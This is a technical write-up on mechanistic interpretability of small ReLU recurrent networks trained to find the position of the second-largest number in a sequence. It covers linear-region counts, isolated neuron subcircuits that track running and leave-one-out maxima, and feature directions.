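1. Written out step by step, an RNN that reads n numbers is an ordinary network with n layers that all use the same weights, as *Path-Normalized Optimization of Recurrent Neural Networks with ReLU Activations* (2016) describes. With d neurons in each layer, it has d × n units that can be on or off.
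2. The number of activation patterns, and hence of regions, grows exponentially with the number of layers.
3. An explanation that goes through the regions one by one makes at least one check in each, which costs at least a bit of surprise and some computation.
4. The total soon exceeds the number of bits in the weights, which is an upper limit on the optimisation that selected the network. It also exceeds the cost of sampling.

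ARC doesn't put numbers on this for M(16,10). The calculations below use only the network's dimensions and accuracy.

### An upper limit on the number of regions

M(16,10) has 160 on-off units, so there are 2¹⁶⁰, or about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸, conceivable activation patterns. Most can never occur. At the first step, for example, each neuron receives only its input weight times x(0), so all 16 neurons switch when x(0) changes sign. This step therefore has two possible patterns instead of 65,536.

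We can get a tighter limit by following the regions as they split. After t inputs, each region is a wedge in t-dimensional space. Within a region from the previous step, every neuron's value before ReLU is a linear function of the inputs, so each neuron can add at most one flat boundary through the origin. Every wedge lies on one side of x(0) = 0, so we can fix x(0) at 1 or −1 and count pieces in the remaining t − 1 dimensions without missing any.

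The number of pieces that d flat boundaries can make is a classical result, which Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, use for networks with one hidden layer. Here it gives at most

S(t) = C(d,0) + C(d,1) + … + C(d,t−1)

pieces per wedge, where C(d,i) is the number of ways to choose i of the d neurons. The first input makes two regions, so the whole network has at most 2 × S(2) × S(3) × … × S(n).

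For M(2,2), S(2) is 3 and the limit is 6, which equals the number of regions in the trained network. For M(4,3), the limit is 2 × 5 × 11 = 110. For M(16,10), the factors rise from 17 at the second input to 50,643 at the tenth.

| Network | On-off units | Conceivable patterns | Upper limit on regions | Bits in the weights, at 32 per weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M(2,2) | 4 | 16 | 6 | 320 |
| M(4,3) | 12 | 4,096 | 110 | 1,024 |
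| M(16,10) | 160 | 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ | 4 × 10³¹ | 13,824 |

If M(16,10) had anything like 4 × 10³¹ regions, one bit for each would be vastly more than the 13,824 bits in its weights. The network couldn't contain that much surprise, because the weights determine the outcome of every check. Nearly all the checks would have to be predictable from the others, but a brute-force explanation counts a full bit for each one, as if it were a new coincidence.

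Checking every region is also far less efficient than sampling. Multiplying out the matrices for one region of M(16,10) takes about 13,000 multiplications, or about 4,000 if the work for the first nine inputs is already done. A random run takes about 2,900. The multiplications needed to check R regions are therefore enough for at least R random runs, and an estimate from R runs has a typical error of √(0.045/R). With 4 × 10³¹ runs, this error is smaller than the rounding error of ordinary computer arithmetic.

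Even that comparison understates the work brute force requires, because it leaves out calculating what fraction of all directions each region covers. In M(2,2), this fraction is the length of an arc, but in ten dimensions there is generally no simple formula for it.

### How many regions ordinary networks have

The argument against checking every region is weak where it relies on the number of regions growing exponentially. That growth rate is an upper limit, and ordinary trained networks usually don't come near it.

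Montufar and colleagues showed in 2014 that suitable weights can make the number of regions grow exponentially with depth, but the lower bounds from this line of work depend on the network's shape. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) restates one early lower bound on the maximum number of regions. The formula divides each layer's width by the number of inputs, rounds each ratio down, multiplies the results together, and then multiplies by a sum like S(t) for the last layer. With ten inputs and 16 neurons per layer, every ratio rounds down to 1, so the bound is only 58,651 regions however many layers there are. It also assumes that all the inputs arrive at the first layer and that each layer has its own weights, so it is little help in estimating the number of regions in M(16,10).

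Hanin and Rolnick asked instead how many regions a typical network has. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019), they proved that along a line through the input space, a randomly initialised network has on average a number of regions proportional to its number of neurons, whatever its depth. Their other paper extends the result to more dimensions. The average number of regions in a given volume of input space is at most about

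(T × number of neurons)^(number of inputs) / (number of inputs)!

where T depends on how steeply the neurons respond to the input and how tightly their biases cluster. Over the whole input space, Hanin and Rolnick expect roughly the same formula with T = 1, although this is a heuristic and not part of the theorem.

A neuron adds many boundaries only if its value before ReLU crosses the switching point many times as the input changes. This requires either very large swings in the value or smaller ones closely lined up with the switching point, and random weights rarely produce either.

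Their experiments suggest that training doesn't change the number of regions much. They trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and counted the regions on a plane through the input space. The count started near half the square of the number of neurons, dipped slightly during training and then recovered. They also trained a 96-neuron network to memorise random labels for points in a plane, a task where more regions should help. The formula predicts 96²/2 = 4,608 regions, and training raised the count by only a small constant factor.

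For M(16,10), the same formula gives 160¹⁰/10!, or about 3 × 10¹⁵, which is about 10¹⁶ times smaller than the upper limit. This estimate is probably still too high, because the network has no biases, and Hanin and Rolnick prove that setting all biases to zero never increases the number of regions. 160 flat boundaries that all pass through the origin, but are otherwise in general position, would make about 3 × 10¹⁴ regions.

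The formula shouldn't be taken too literally for small networks. For M(4,3), it gives 288 regions, when at most 110 are possible.

ARC's conclusion about M(16,10) still holds by a wide margin with the lower count. At one bit per region, 3 × 10¹⁵ regions would take about 200 billion times as many bits as the weights. Using as many samples as there are regions would estimate the network's accuracy with a typical error of about four billionths, and few people need a more precise estimate.

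The typical number of regions still grows exponentially with sequence length, though for a slightly different reason from the one ARC gives. In an ordinary network with a fixed number of inputs, the typical number depends on how many neurons there are and hardly at all on how they are arranged in layers, so adding layers increases it only polynomially. But in an RNN that reads one number per step, each step adds an input as well as a layer, and the number of inputs is the exponent in the formula. With 16 neurons, each additional number in the sequence multiplies the typical number of regions by about 40.

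Hidden size, d, affects the number of regions much less than sequence length, which causes the exponential growth. For a fixed sequence length, both the upper limit and the typical count are polynomials in d. A network with 16 neurons that read only three numbers would have at most 4,658 regions, fewer than the 10,240 bits in its weights, and a computer could check them all in moments.

### Shared weights and the difficulty of counting

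These estimates for M(16,10) rely on a theory that doesn't strictly apply to it. Hanin and Rolnick assume that no two connections share a weight, but an RNN uses the same matrices at every step. They believed that analogous results hold for convolutional networks, which also share weights, but hadn't checked the details. The 2023 survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* describes extensions of their work to other activation functions and to data that lie on curved surfaces, but these don't settle the recurrent case.

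Repetition in particular gives some reason to worry. Hanin and Rolnick describe a construction by Telgarsky in which only 3n + 4 neurons produce a sawtooth with 2ⁿ teeth. It repeatedly folds an interval in half, doubling the number of teeth each time. A recurrent network can do this with one set of weights. However, adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights and biases destroys most of the teeth, which suggests that training is unlikely to find such a structure unless the task strongly rewards it. Finding the second-largest number doesn't obviously require such a structure.

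Counting the regions directly would settle the matter for any one network. Hanin and Rolnick do this in their experiments by adding neurons one at a time, keeping a list of the current regions and checking which of them each new neuron cuts. This would be easy for M(4,3), but for M(16,10) the list would become far too long if the typical count is even roughly right.

A general shortcut is unlikely. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) proves that even approximating the number of regions is NP-hard for networks with two hidden layers, so a fast method would also solve a large class of problems that have no known fast solution. The proof turns a logical formula into a network that has at least two regions if some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula, and one region otherwise. Placing k copies of the network side by side, each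 with its own inputs, gives at least 2ᵏ regions if the formula can be satisfied and still only one if it can't. Any method that could distinguish one region from 2ᵏ would therefore determine whether the formula has a solution. This result concerns the worst case, and the networks in the proof are very different from M(16,10), so a special method for second-argmax networks is still possible.

The total number of regions may not matter for an accuracy estimate. If a few thousand regions contained nearly all the probability, one could check those and use a crude default for the rest. A rough test is to draw random sequences and record how often two of them share an activation pattern. If there were 10¹⁵ regions, all about equally likely, the first match would usually take tens of millions of draws. A much earlier match would show that the probability is concentrated, though a mechanistic estimate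 would still require deriving the important regions from the weights.

Grouping regions that have the same formula can't reduce the work of checking much, either. Hanin and Rolnick show that in networks without shared weights, two activation patterns almost always give different linear functions, provided that each pattern leaves at least one neuron on in every layer. ARC's handcrafted two-neuron network, which has the same formula in all four regions, is a rare exception.

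### The 32-parameter network

M(4,3) lies between a network that a person can check by hand and one that no computer could check exhaustively. It gives the wrong position about once in 67 sequences. ARC analyses it much as it does M(2,2) but considers it already too deep for a purely brute-force explanation to be adequate.

It is less clear for M(4,3) than for M(16,10) that a region-by-region explanation would be too long. ARC used about 40 bits for the six regions of M(2,2), and at that rate the 110 regions of M(4,3) would take a little over 700. That is within the upper limit of 1,024 bits, the size of the weights. But this limit is loose, since for M(2,2) it is eight times the number of bits ARC used. If training selected M(4,3) to a similar degree, a full explanation should take only about 130 bits.

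Computation seems to be less of an obstacle here. With three inputs, each region meets the sphere of directions in a polygon, whose area follows from its corner angles. A rough count suggests that calculating the exact accuracy would take about as much arithmetic as a few thousand random runs. Estimating the accuracy from that many runs would still leave a typical error of about 0.2 percentage points. Exhaustive checking should therefore beat sampling when one wants a precise answer, but not when there is only enough computation for a few hundred runs. ARC's objection to brute force in this network presumably has more to do with surprise than with computation.

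ARC uses approximate symmetries in the weights to reduce the number of checks. The handcrafted two-neuron network is a simple case where the symmetry is exact. Reversing the signs of both inputs swaps the values of the two neurons and swaps the two logits. This is the correct behaviour, because reversing the signs also reverses which number is smaller. The symmetry groups the network's four regions into two pairs, so only one region in each pair needs to be checked.

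When a symmetry is only approximate, the second region's coefficients differ slightly from those predicted using the first. Merging the checks saves computation and bits but introduces an error, and, as with M(2,2), establishing the symmetry also takes work.

George Robinson and Jacob Hilton wrote up the full analysis of M(4,3) in two sets of notes. Hilton's notes contain two mechanistic estimates of the accuracy, which need different amounts of computation because they exploit different approximate symmetries. ARC tested the method on copies of the network with noise added to the weights and found that it roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. ARC is less sure that it fully understands M(4,3) than it is about M(2,2).

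As with the smaller network, the analysis led to a better handcrafted version, with help from correspondence with Michael Sklar. It is right 99.99% of the time and makes about one error for every 150 the trained network makes. This is good evidence that ARC has found an algorithm close to the one M(4,3) approximates, but weaker evidence about the trained network's errors, since the handcrafted weights remove nearly all of them.

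Symmetry alone seems unlikely to make brute force practical for longer sequences. A symmetry that pairs up regions halves the number of checks, but each additional number in the sequence multiplies the number of regions by about 40 for a network with 16 neurons. Even if M(16,10) treated all 3.6 million orderings of its ten positions alike, so that one check covered every ordering, the typical region count would still leave more than 800 million checks. The network can't have this symmetry exactly, because it reads the positions one after another.

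### Shorter arguments about the largest of k tokens

Small transformers trained to output the largest of k input tokens raise a similar problem, except that they have a finite number of possible inputs. A brute-force proof of accuracy runs the network on every one. With 64 possible tokens, a computer can check all of the roughly 17 million sequences of four, but there are more than 10¹⁸ sequences of ten.

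The shorter proofs by Gross, Agrawal, Chan and others avoid this by using known structure in the weights to treat many sequences together, but their bounds are looser. Topos Institute (2024) slides on this work list noise in the weights and exponential growth with the number of layers among the open problems. These proofs therefore face the same difficulty with depth as ARC's region-by-region explanations.

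Wu (2024) explains his approximate method in *max of k Heuristic Estimator*. His network takes ten different numbers between 1 and 64 and has a single attention layer, which sets how much weight each position gets in producing the answer. He estimates the network's soft accuracy, the average probability it assigns to the correct number.

Wu's method handles the roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ possible inputs in about 2,000 groups, each made up of inputs with the same largest number and the same last number. For each group, it works out from the weights how the attention scores are distributed. It stores each distribution as ten averages, one for each tenth of the distribution, and combines distributions as though they were independent. The method needs little computation because it ignores how the distributions depend on one another, which an exact calculation would have to track. Its running time grows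 only with the logarithm of the sequence length, while the number of inputs grows exponentially.

The estimate takes about three seconds to compute. For the trained network, the estimated accuracy is 0.99992, and the measured accuracy is 0.99990. This close match is weak evidence for the method, because simply assuming that a nearly perfect network works would also give a good estimate. Wu also tested the method on 100 copies of the network with random noise added to every weight. On these, the estimates were too high by about 2.5 percentage points on average. Random sampling would need at most 400 runs to reach a typical error that small.

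Wu's method avoids the exponential cost because one attention layer lets it summarise the other eight or nine numbers in a few distributions. M(16,10) passes its information through ten rounds of ReLU, and an independence assumption that causes little error in one round could cause large errors after ten. A short calculation also doesn't guarantee a full explanation. Wu hasn't done the surprise accounting in detail, but he strongly suspects that the method uses more bits than the size of the network allows.

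## Finding groups of neurons that compute on their own

M(16,10) picks the right position 95.3% of the time and has far too many linear regions to check one by one. ARC therefore divides up the network instead of the inputs, looking for small groups of neurons that it can analyse while ignoring the rest. It found a group of two neurons and extended it to five. A short formula approximately describes what each of the five computes on any sequence.

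### What makes a group isolated

A group of neurons is an approximately isolated subcircuit if, after rescaling, all the weights into the group from neurons outside it are near zero. Row i of Whh lists what neuron i receives, so for a group G the condition is that

|Whh(i,j)| is much smaller than 1 for every neuron i in G and every neuron j outside G.

The condition does not restrict the group's input weights in Whi, the weights among its neurons, or the weights from the group to the rest of the network.

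If the weights from outside were exactly zero, the group would be a complete RNN in its own right. Its neurons would follow the rule

g(t+1) = ReLU(A g(t) + b x(t)),

where g(t) lists the values of the group's neurons, A contains the weights among them and b contains their input weights. This is the full network's rule with fewer neurons. One could delete every other neuron, and the values in the group would stay the same at every step.

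Isolation concerns only what the group receives. The other neurons may still depend heavily on the group, so deleting it could ruin everything they compute. Isolated groups are therefore compatible with Keane's finding that removing almost any neuron badly damages the network's accuracy.

Most interpretability researchers use "circuit" more loosely. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a circuit as a subgraph of the network's computational graph, whose nodes are components or features and whose edges are the information flowing between them. Under this definition, a circuit can receive any amount of information from outside.

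Researchers often find circuits of this kind by removing neurons and seeing how the output changes. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) does this for a small language model that gives the word "eat" a probability of 0.98 after a sentence about a hungry boy looking for something. The method ranks neurons by their effect on that probability and adds them to the circuit until it passes two tests, one that sets every neuron outside the circuit to zero and one that sets every neuron inside it to zero. Eleven neurons were enough for this sentence, and the median for 15 other examples was 12.

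A circuit found in this way explains one prediction on one text, and the circuit for another text may use different neurons. Isolation is a property of the weights, so it doesn't depend on which sequence the network reads. However, an isolated group may not explain any of the network's answers by itself.

ARC's approach here resembles early work on narrow models. According to *MINAR* (2026), researchers in that work combined expert hypotheses with examining the parameters by hand. Interest in much larger language models later led the field to automate the search for circuits.

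### Searching for isolated groups

The search involves rescaling the neurons, ignoring every recurrent weight below some threshold, and then looking for groups with no remaining connections from outside.

Sixteen neurons form only 120 pairs and 65,536 subsets in total. Testing every subset takes about four million comparisons, which a computer can do almost instantly.

A faster method starts with one neuron, adds every neuron that sends it a strong signal, then adds every neuron that sends those a strong signal, and continues until there are no more to add. The result is the smallest isolated group that contains the starting neuron. Every other isolated group is a union of groups found this way, so 16 searches, one from each neuron, are enough to identify them all. The full set of 16 neurons is always isolated, so finding it is uninformative.

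The scale of the neurons causes more trouble than the number of subsets. Multiplying the value of each neuron i by c(i) multiplies the weight from neuron j to neuron i by c(i)/c(j), which leaves zero weights at zero but can make a small weight large. Multiplying the values of all the neurons outside a group by 1,000 would divide the weights from those neurons into the group by 1,000. The group would then look isolated, although the signals reaching it would be as strong as before. The neurons outside the group therefore need a sensible scale as much as those inside it.

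*Path-Normalized Optimization of Recurrent Neural Networks with ReLU Activations* proves that an RNN of this kind allows individual neurons to be rescaled only if each neuron keeps the same constant at every step. In an ordinary network, one could rescale a neuron in a single layer, but an RNN reuses its weights at every step. For M(16,10), this leaves 16 constants to choose, one for each neuron.

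Making every input weight +1 or −1, as ARC did for M(2,2), fails for neuron 2 of M(16,10), whose input weight is close to zero. Some invented weights show what would go wrong. Suppose that before rescaling:

- neuron 4 has an input weight of 2 and neuron 2 has one of 0.01;
- the weight from neuron 4 to neuron 2 is 0.25;
- the weight from neuron 2 to neuron 4 is −4.

Setting both input weights to 1 requires c(4) = 0.5 and c(2) = 100. The weight from neuron 4 to neuron 2 becomes 50, and the weight from neuron 2 to neuron 4 becomes −0.02. A search that ignored small weights would drop the second connection, even though the two neurons influence each other just as much as before.

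It is better to scale neuron 2 by its recurrent weights. Choosing c(2) = 2 makes the weight from neuron 4 to neuron 2 exactly 1 and the weight back −1. Neuron 2's input weight becomes 0.02, which we can safely treat as small. The product of the two recurrent weights is −1 under either scaling, because the constants cancel around any loop.

Choosing the threshold also takes judgement. A threshold that is too low may leave the whole network as the only isolated group, and one that is too high removes connections that matter. Small weights can also add up. Fourteen outside neurons, each with a value of 1 and a weight of 0.05 into the group, would together contribute 0.7.

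One of the 120 pairs could also look isolated by luck, but only if all 28 weights it receives from the other 14 neurons happened to be small. If each weight had an independent 50% chance of being small, the expected number of isolated pairs would be less than one two-millionth. With an 80% chance, it would still be only about 0.2. Trained weights aren't independent, so these figures are only a guide, but they suggest that an isolated pair is worth investigating.

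Once the search has found a group, someone still has to work out what it computes, and a list of near-zero weights doesn't help with that.

### How neurons 2 and 4 keep a running maximum

In M(16,10), ARC noticed that neurons 2 and 4 have "no strong connections to the outputs of any other neurons". It later added neurons 6 and 7 to this group, and then neuron 1. ARC rounds the rescaled weights into these five neurons to whole numbers, as shown in the table.

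| Receiving neuron | From the input | From 2 | From 4 | From 6 | From 7 | From 1 | From each of the other 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | −1 | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The first two rows show that neuron 2 takes in the sum of neurons 2 and 4, and neuron 4 takes in the new input minus that sum. Together they track the largest number so far.

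To state this exactly, let the running maximum m(t) be the larger of zero and the largest of the first t inputs, x(0) to x(t−1). Before any input arrives it is zero, so m(0) = 0, and we also set m(t) = 0 for negative t. If the weights are exactly those in the table, then after t steps

neuron 2 = m(t−1), and neuron 4 = m(t) − m(t−1).

Neuron 2 therefore holds the previous running maximum, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest input exceeds that maximum, or zero if it doesn't.

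The proof is by induction and uses the identity

ReLU(a − b) = max(a, b) − b.

If a is larger than b, both sides equal a − b. Otherwise, both sides equal zero.

At the start, both neurons are zero, which agrees with the formulas for t = 0. Now suppose the formulas hold after t steps. The two neurons then add up to m(t), because m(t−1) cancels. When the network reads x(t), the new values are

neuron 2 = ReLU(m(t)) = m(t),

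neuron 4 = ReLU(x(t) − m(t)) = max(x(t), m(t)) − m(t) = m(t+1) − m(t).

The first line holds because m(t) is never negative, so ReLU does not change it. The second uses the identity with a = x(t) and b = m(t). The two results are the same formulas one step later, so by induction they hold for every t.

A single neuron couldn't compute the maximum. While a neuron stays positive, its new value is a fixed weighted sum of its old value and the input, and no such sum always gives the larger of two positive numbers. The identity max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b) splits the maximum into two parts. Neuron 2 carries b and neuron 4 carries ReLU(a − b). One step later, neuron 2 receives both.

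The proof also avoids having to check every region. Neuron 4 is positive exactly when the latest input is a new positive record, and any combination of steps can produce records. Over ten inputs, these two neurons alone therefore have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 activation patterns. A region-by-region explanation would go through them all, and an eleventh input would double their number. The induction covers every pattern at once, and its length doesn't depend on the length of the sequence.

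### Adding neurons 6, 7 and 1

Neurons 6 and 7 depend only on the current input and on neurons 2 and 4, not on themselves or each other, so adding them to the group keeps it isolated.

Neuron 7 takes in the sum of neurons 2 and 4, which is m(t), minus the new input. By the same identity, its new value is

ReLU(m(t) − x(t)) = max(m(t), x(t)) − x(t) = m(t+1) − x(t).

Neuron 7 thus measures how far the latest input falls below the running maximum, and is zero when the latest input sets or equals that maximum. Keane independently described it as making "a fairly pure comparison" with the running maximum.

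Neuron 6 takes in neuron 2 but not neuron 4. Neuron 2 is one step behind, so neuron 6 compares the new input with an out-of-date maximum:

ReLU(m(t−1) − x(t)) = max(m(t−1), x(t)) − x(t).

The maximum on the right is a leave-one-out maximum, meaning the larger of zero and the largest input when one position is ignored. It covers every input up to x(t) except x(t−1). Neuron 6 holds this maximum minus the latest input.

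Neuron 1 goes back one position further. It takes in neurons 2, 4 and 6 with a weight of +1, and neuron 7 and the current input with a weight of −1. After t steps, the values it is about to combine are

neuron 2 + neuron 4 = m(t),

neuron 6 − neuron 7 = max(m(t−2), x(t−1)) − m(t).

In the second line, both neurons contain −x(t−1), and subtracting one from the other removes it. Adding the two lines removes m(t) as well and leaves max(m(t−2), x(t−1)). This is the leave-one-out maximum from neuron 6, without the subtracted input. Neuron 1 compares it with x(t), so its new value is

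ReLU(max(m(t−2), x(t−1)) − x(t)) = max(m(t−2), x(t−1), x(t)) − x(t).

This time, the maximum leaves out x(t−2). We can now write all five formulas for the state after t steps, when x(t−1) is the latest input:

| Neuron | Value after t steps | Input left out of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | m(t−1) | the latest |
| 4 | m(t) − m(t−1) | none in the first term, the latest in the second |
| 6 | max(m(t−2), x(t−1)) − x(t−1) | the second-latest |
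| 7 | m(t) − x(t−1) | none |
| 1 | max(m(t−3), x(t−2), x(t−1)) − x(t−1) | the third-latest |

For the first step or two, where a formula mentions an input that doesn't exist, one simply ignores that term.

The neurons form layers, though the network wasn't designed with these layers. Neurons 2 and 4 depend only on themselves, each other and the input. Neurons 6 and 7 depend only on neurons 2 and 4 and the input, and neuron 1 depends only on those four neurons and the input. Only neurons 2 and 4 form a loop, so they are the group's only long-term memory. The values of neurons 6, 7 and 1 are recomputed at each step from the earlier layers' values at the previous step.

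The same method could extend the chain indefinitely. For example, another neuron could leave out the fourth-latest input by taking in neurons 2, 4 and 1 with a weight of +1, and neuron 7 and the input with a weight of −1. In the trained network, however, most of the other 11 neurons are more densely connected, and ARC doesn't extend the chain past neuron 1.

### A sequence of four numbers

The sequence 0.5, 1.2, −0.3, 0.9 shows all five neurons at work. With the rounded weights, their values after each input are as follows:

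| Input just read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 6 | Neuron 7 | Neuron 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.3 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

The second input raises the maximum from 0.5 to 1.2, so neuron 4 holds the increase of 0.7. At the third step, neuron 2 takes in 0.5 + 0.7 = 1.2 and neuron 4 drops to zero. Neuron 7 is 1.2 + 0.3 = 1.5, the distance from −0.3 to the new maximum. Neuron 6 is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, the distance from −0.3 to the old maximum of 0.5.

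The last row comes from the third row and the input 0.9:

- Neuron 2 is ReLU(1.2 + 0) = 1.2.
- Neuron 4 is ReLU(0.9 − 1.2 − 0) = 0.
- Neuron 6 is ReLU(1.2 − 0.9) = 0.3.
- Neuron 7 is ReLU(1.2 + 0 − 0.9) = 0.3.
- Neuron 1 is ReLU(1.2 + 0 + 0.8 − 1.5 − 0.9) = ReLU(−0.4) = 0.

The formula for neuron 1 gives the same result. Without the third-latest input (1.2), the largest number is 0.9. The latest input is also 0.9, so subtracting it leaves zero.

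M(16,10) reads ten numbers, so this is its state partway through a sequence. But if six negative numbers came before these four, the final values would be the same, because every maximum in the formulas includes zero. The correct answer for that sequence would be position 9, where 0.9 arrives.

### Where the maximum was

Neurons 7 and 1 both subtract the latest input, so the gap between them is just the difference between two maxima:

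neuron 7 − neuron 1 = (maximum of all inputs so far) − (maximum without the third-latest input),

where both maxima count zero as a candidate. Leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest. The gap is therefore positive exactly when the third-latest input is positive and larger than all the others. Its size is the lead of that input over the runner-up, or over zero if no other input is positive. In the example, the gap after the last step is 0.3, which is 1.2 − 0.9, and the maximum did arrive third from the end.

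Other combinations detect when the maximum is in one of the two most recent positions. Neuron 4 is positive when the latest input is the largest, and neuron 7 minus neuron 6 is positive when the second-latest is. In the table, neuron 4 is 0.7 just after the input 1.2 arrives, which is its lead over the next-largest input. One step later, the same lead appears in neurons 7 and 6, as 1.5 − 0.8 = 0.7. After another step, the lead appears in neurons 7 and 1, where it has shrunk to 0.3 because 0.9 is now the second-largest input.

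The five neurons thus encode the time since the maximum arrived as a pattern of values. Differences like these are weighted sums of neurons, and such sums also matter in the rest of the network.

In the example, the five neurons are enough to find the second-largest number. The gap shows that the maximum was third from the end. Neuron 1 is zero, so the latest input is the largest of the remaining inputs and therefore the second-largest overall.

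This example is unusual, however. With ten random inputs, the maximum is among the last three only about 30% of the time. Even then, the five values determine the position of the second-largest number with certainty only when the maximum is second or third from the end and the second-largest is the last input. This happens in just 2 of the 90 ways to place the two largest numbers among ten positions, so for nearly all sequences the network must also use its other neurons to find the answer.

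Another limitation is that the maxima can't fall below zero, so they give no information about the second-largest number when it is negative. With ten Gaussian inputs, this has a probability of only 11/1,024, or about 1.1%, because at least nine of them have to be negative.

### How well the account is supported

ARC's account of these five neurons comes directly from the weights. It covers five input weights and five rows of 16 recurrent weights, which make up 85 of the network's 432 parameters. Rounded, 15 of the 85 are +1 or −1 and the other 70 are zero.

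Rescaling alone can't explain this pattern. It allows one free constant for each of the five neurons, so it can set the size of at most five of the 15 large weights to 1. The other ten are also close to 1 in size, and rescaling by positive constants can't change any of the signs. These ten matches make the maxima cancel neatly in the formulas.

For the rounded weights, the formulas are proven to hold for every sequence of real numbers, whatever its length, so they meet ARC's demand that an explanation should not generalise from examples. Keane's observations provide some separate behavioural evidence. Keane described neuron 7 in much the same way, and sorted most of the neurons into three types but set neurons 2, 4 and 9 apart as special cases. Neurons 2 and 4 are the pair that ARC found to be isolated.

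The trained network's weights aren't rounded, so applying the formulas to it requires assuming that the 70 small weights can be dropped and the large ones rounded to 1. The proof doesn't justify either step. ARC says that the approximation error becomes more significant for more complex neurons, which makes sense for neuron 1, since it combines four others that each have their own errors. Determining how much these errors affect the network's accuracy is a separate and harder problem.

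The five formulas would be fairly easy to test directly. One could run the trained network and compare each neuron's value with its formula, or hold the other 11 neurons at zero and see how much the five values change. They should change very little if the group is nearly isolated. Either test would show how good the approximation is on typical inputs, but not in a form that a mechanistic estimate could use.

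The account also doesn't yet cover how the network uses what these neurons compute. The gap between neurons 7 and 1 contains information about the maximum's position, but the network may not rely on it. Showing that it does would require following the weights from these neurons to the other 11 and to the ten logits. For more detail on the network, ARC refers readers to Zihao Chen's notes, *RNNs for the 2nd argmax*, and an accompanying notebook.

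It is also unclear whether other networks trained on the same task contain the same group. ARC thinks the version in its official collection is probably fairly similar, but hasn't analysed that version. Neurons are numbered arbitrarily, so any counterparts of these five would probably have different numbers. The five roles can be assigned to 16 neurons in 524,160 ways, few enough for a computer to check each one against the table of weights.

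## Feature directions and the neurons that resist separation

In M(16,10), the running maximum m(t) is the sum of neurons 2 and 4, and neither neuron tracks it alone. Someone who studied the 16 neurons one at a time would miss it, even though three of the five neurons in the isolated group receive exactly this sum at every step.

### Directions and the weights that use them

A feature direction is a weighted sum of hidden neurons whose value tracks a meaningful quantity. If v is a list of 16 weights, one per neuron, the value of the feature after t steps is v · h(t), the sum of each neuron's value times its weight. A single neuron is the special case where one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. For the running maximum, the weights in v are +1 for neurons 2 and 4 and 0 for the rest.

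Any list of 16 numbers defines a direction, so it takes some further evidence to call one a feature. The recurrent weights can provide this, because each row of Whh is a list of 16 numbers and so defines the direction that one neuron takes in. With ARC's rounded weights, the five neurons of the isolated group use only three directions:

| Weighted sum of neurons | Value after t steps | Which neurons receive it |
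|---|---|---|
| 2 | m(t−1), the maximum without the latest input | 6 |
| 2 + 4 | m(t), the maximum of all inputs so far | 2 and 7, and 4 with a minus sign |
| 2 + 4 + 6 − 7 | max(m(t−2), x(t−1)), the maximum without the second-latest input | 1 |

For example, after the inputs 0.5, 1.2 and −0.3, neurons 2, 4, 6 and 7 hold 1.2, 0, 0.8 and 1.5. The combination in the last row is 1.2 + 0 + 0.8 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is the largest input other than the second-latest one, 1.2. None of the four neurons holds 0.5 itself.

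Rescaling a neuron changes the angles between feature directions but not the features' values, because doubling the neuron's value halves its weight in the sum. The directions for "2" and "2 + 4" are 45 degrees apart in the table's units, but would be only about 6 degrees apart if neuron 4's value were ten times as large. Angles between directions therefore mean little unless the neurons have sensible scales.

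### Ten leave-one-out maxima

For a sequence of ten numbers, let L(k) be the leave-one-out maximum that excludes position k, where k can be any position, including the last. If the two largest numbers are both positive, L(k) equals the second-largest when k is the position of the largest, and equals the largest for the other nine values of k. The ten values together therefore give the position of the largest number and the size of the second-largest.

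Twelve neurons are enough to hold all ten inputs. Neurons 2, 6 and 1 already cover the three latest inputs, and seven more neurons of the same kind would cover the rest. Neurons of this kind subtract the latest input, so neurons 4 and 7 are also needed to cancel it, which brings the total to 12.

ARC extended the idea to a network with handwritten weights, which uses 22 hidden neurons to form all ten leave-one-out maxima and is right 99% of the time. It has 726 parameters, compared with 432 for the trained network.

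The ten final maxima don't determine the answer. For example, the three-number lists 0.9, 2.0, 0.3 and 0.3, 2.0, 0.9 have the same leave-one-out maxima (2.0, 0.9, 2.0), but the second-largest number is at position 0 in the first list and position 2 in the second. A network that uses these features must also keep some record of when the second-largest number arrived.

ARC doesn't say what causes the errors on the remaining 1% of sequences. One possible source is the 1.1% of sequences whose second-largest number is negative, since none of the maxima can fall below zero. A model that failed on exactly these sequences would be right 98.9% of the time, or 99.0% if it guessed among the positions still possible. Both figures are consistent with an error rate of about 1%. Running the model only on sequences with at least two positive inputs would show whether it makes other mistakes.

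The same weakness can't explain most of the trained network's errors. M(16,10) is wrong on 4.7% of sequences, so at least 3.6 percentage points must come from sequences where the second-largest number is positive.

### What a handcrafted model can prove

The handcrafted version of M(2,2) has the same two neurons as the trained network, with the same signs on every weight, so it is obvious which neuron corresponds to which. For M(16,10), the handcrafted model has six more neurons than the trained one, and ARC hasn't matched most of the trained neurons to handcrafted ones.

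The handcrafted model proves that a network of this type can use leave-one-out maxima to find the second-largest number almost every time. It is therefore reasonable to look for these maxima in the trained network, but the handcrafted model is not evidence that the trained network has all ten. Only three are known to be there, each leaving out one of the three latest inputs. The other seven would have to come from the neurons outside the isolated group, probably as weighted sums of several neurons.

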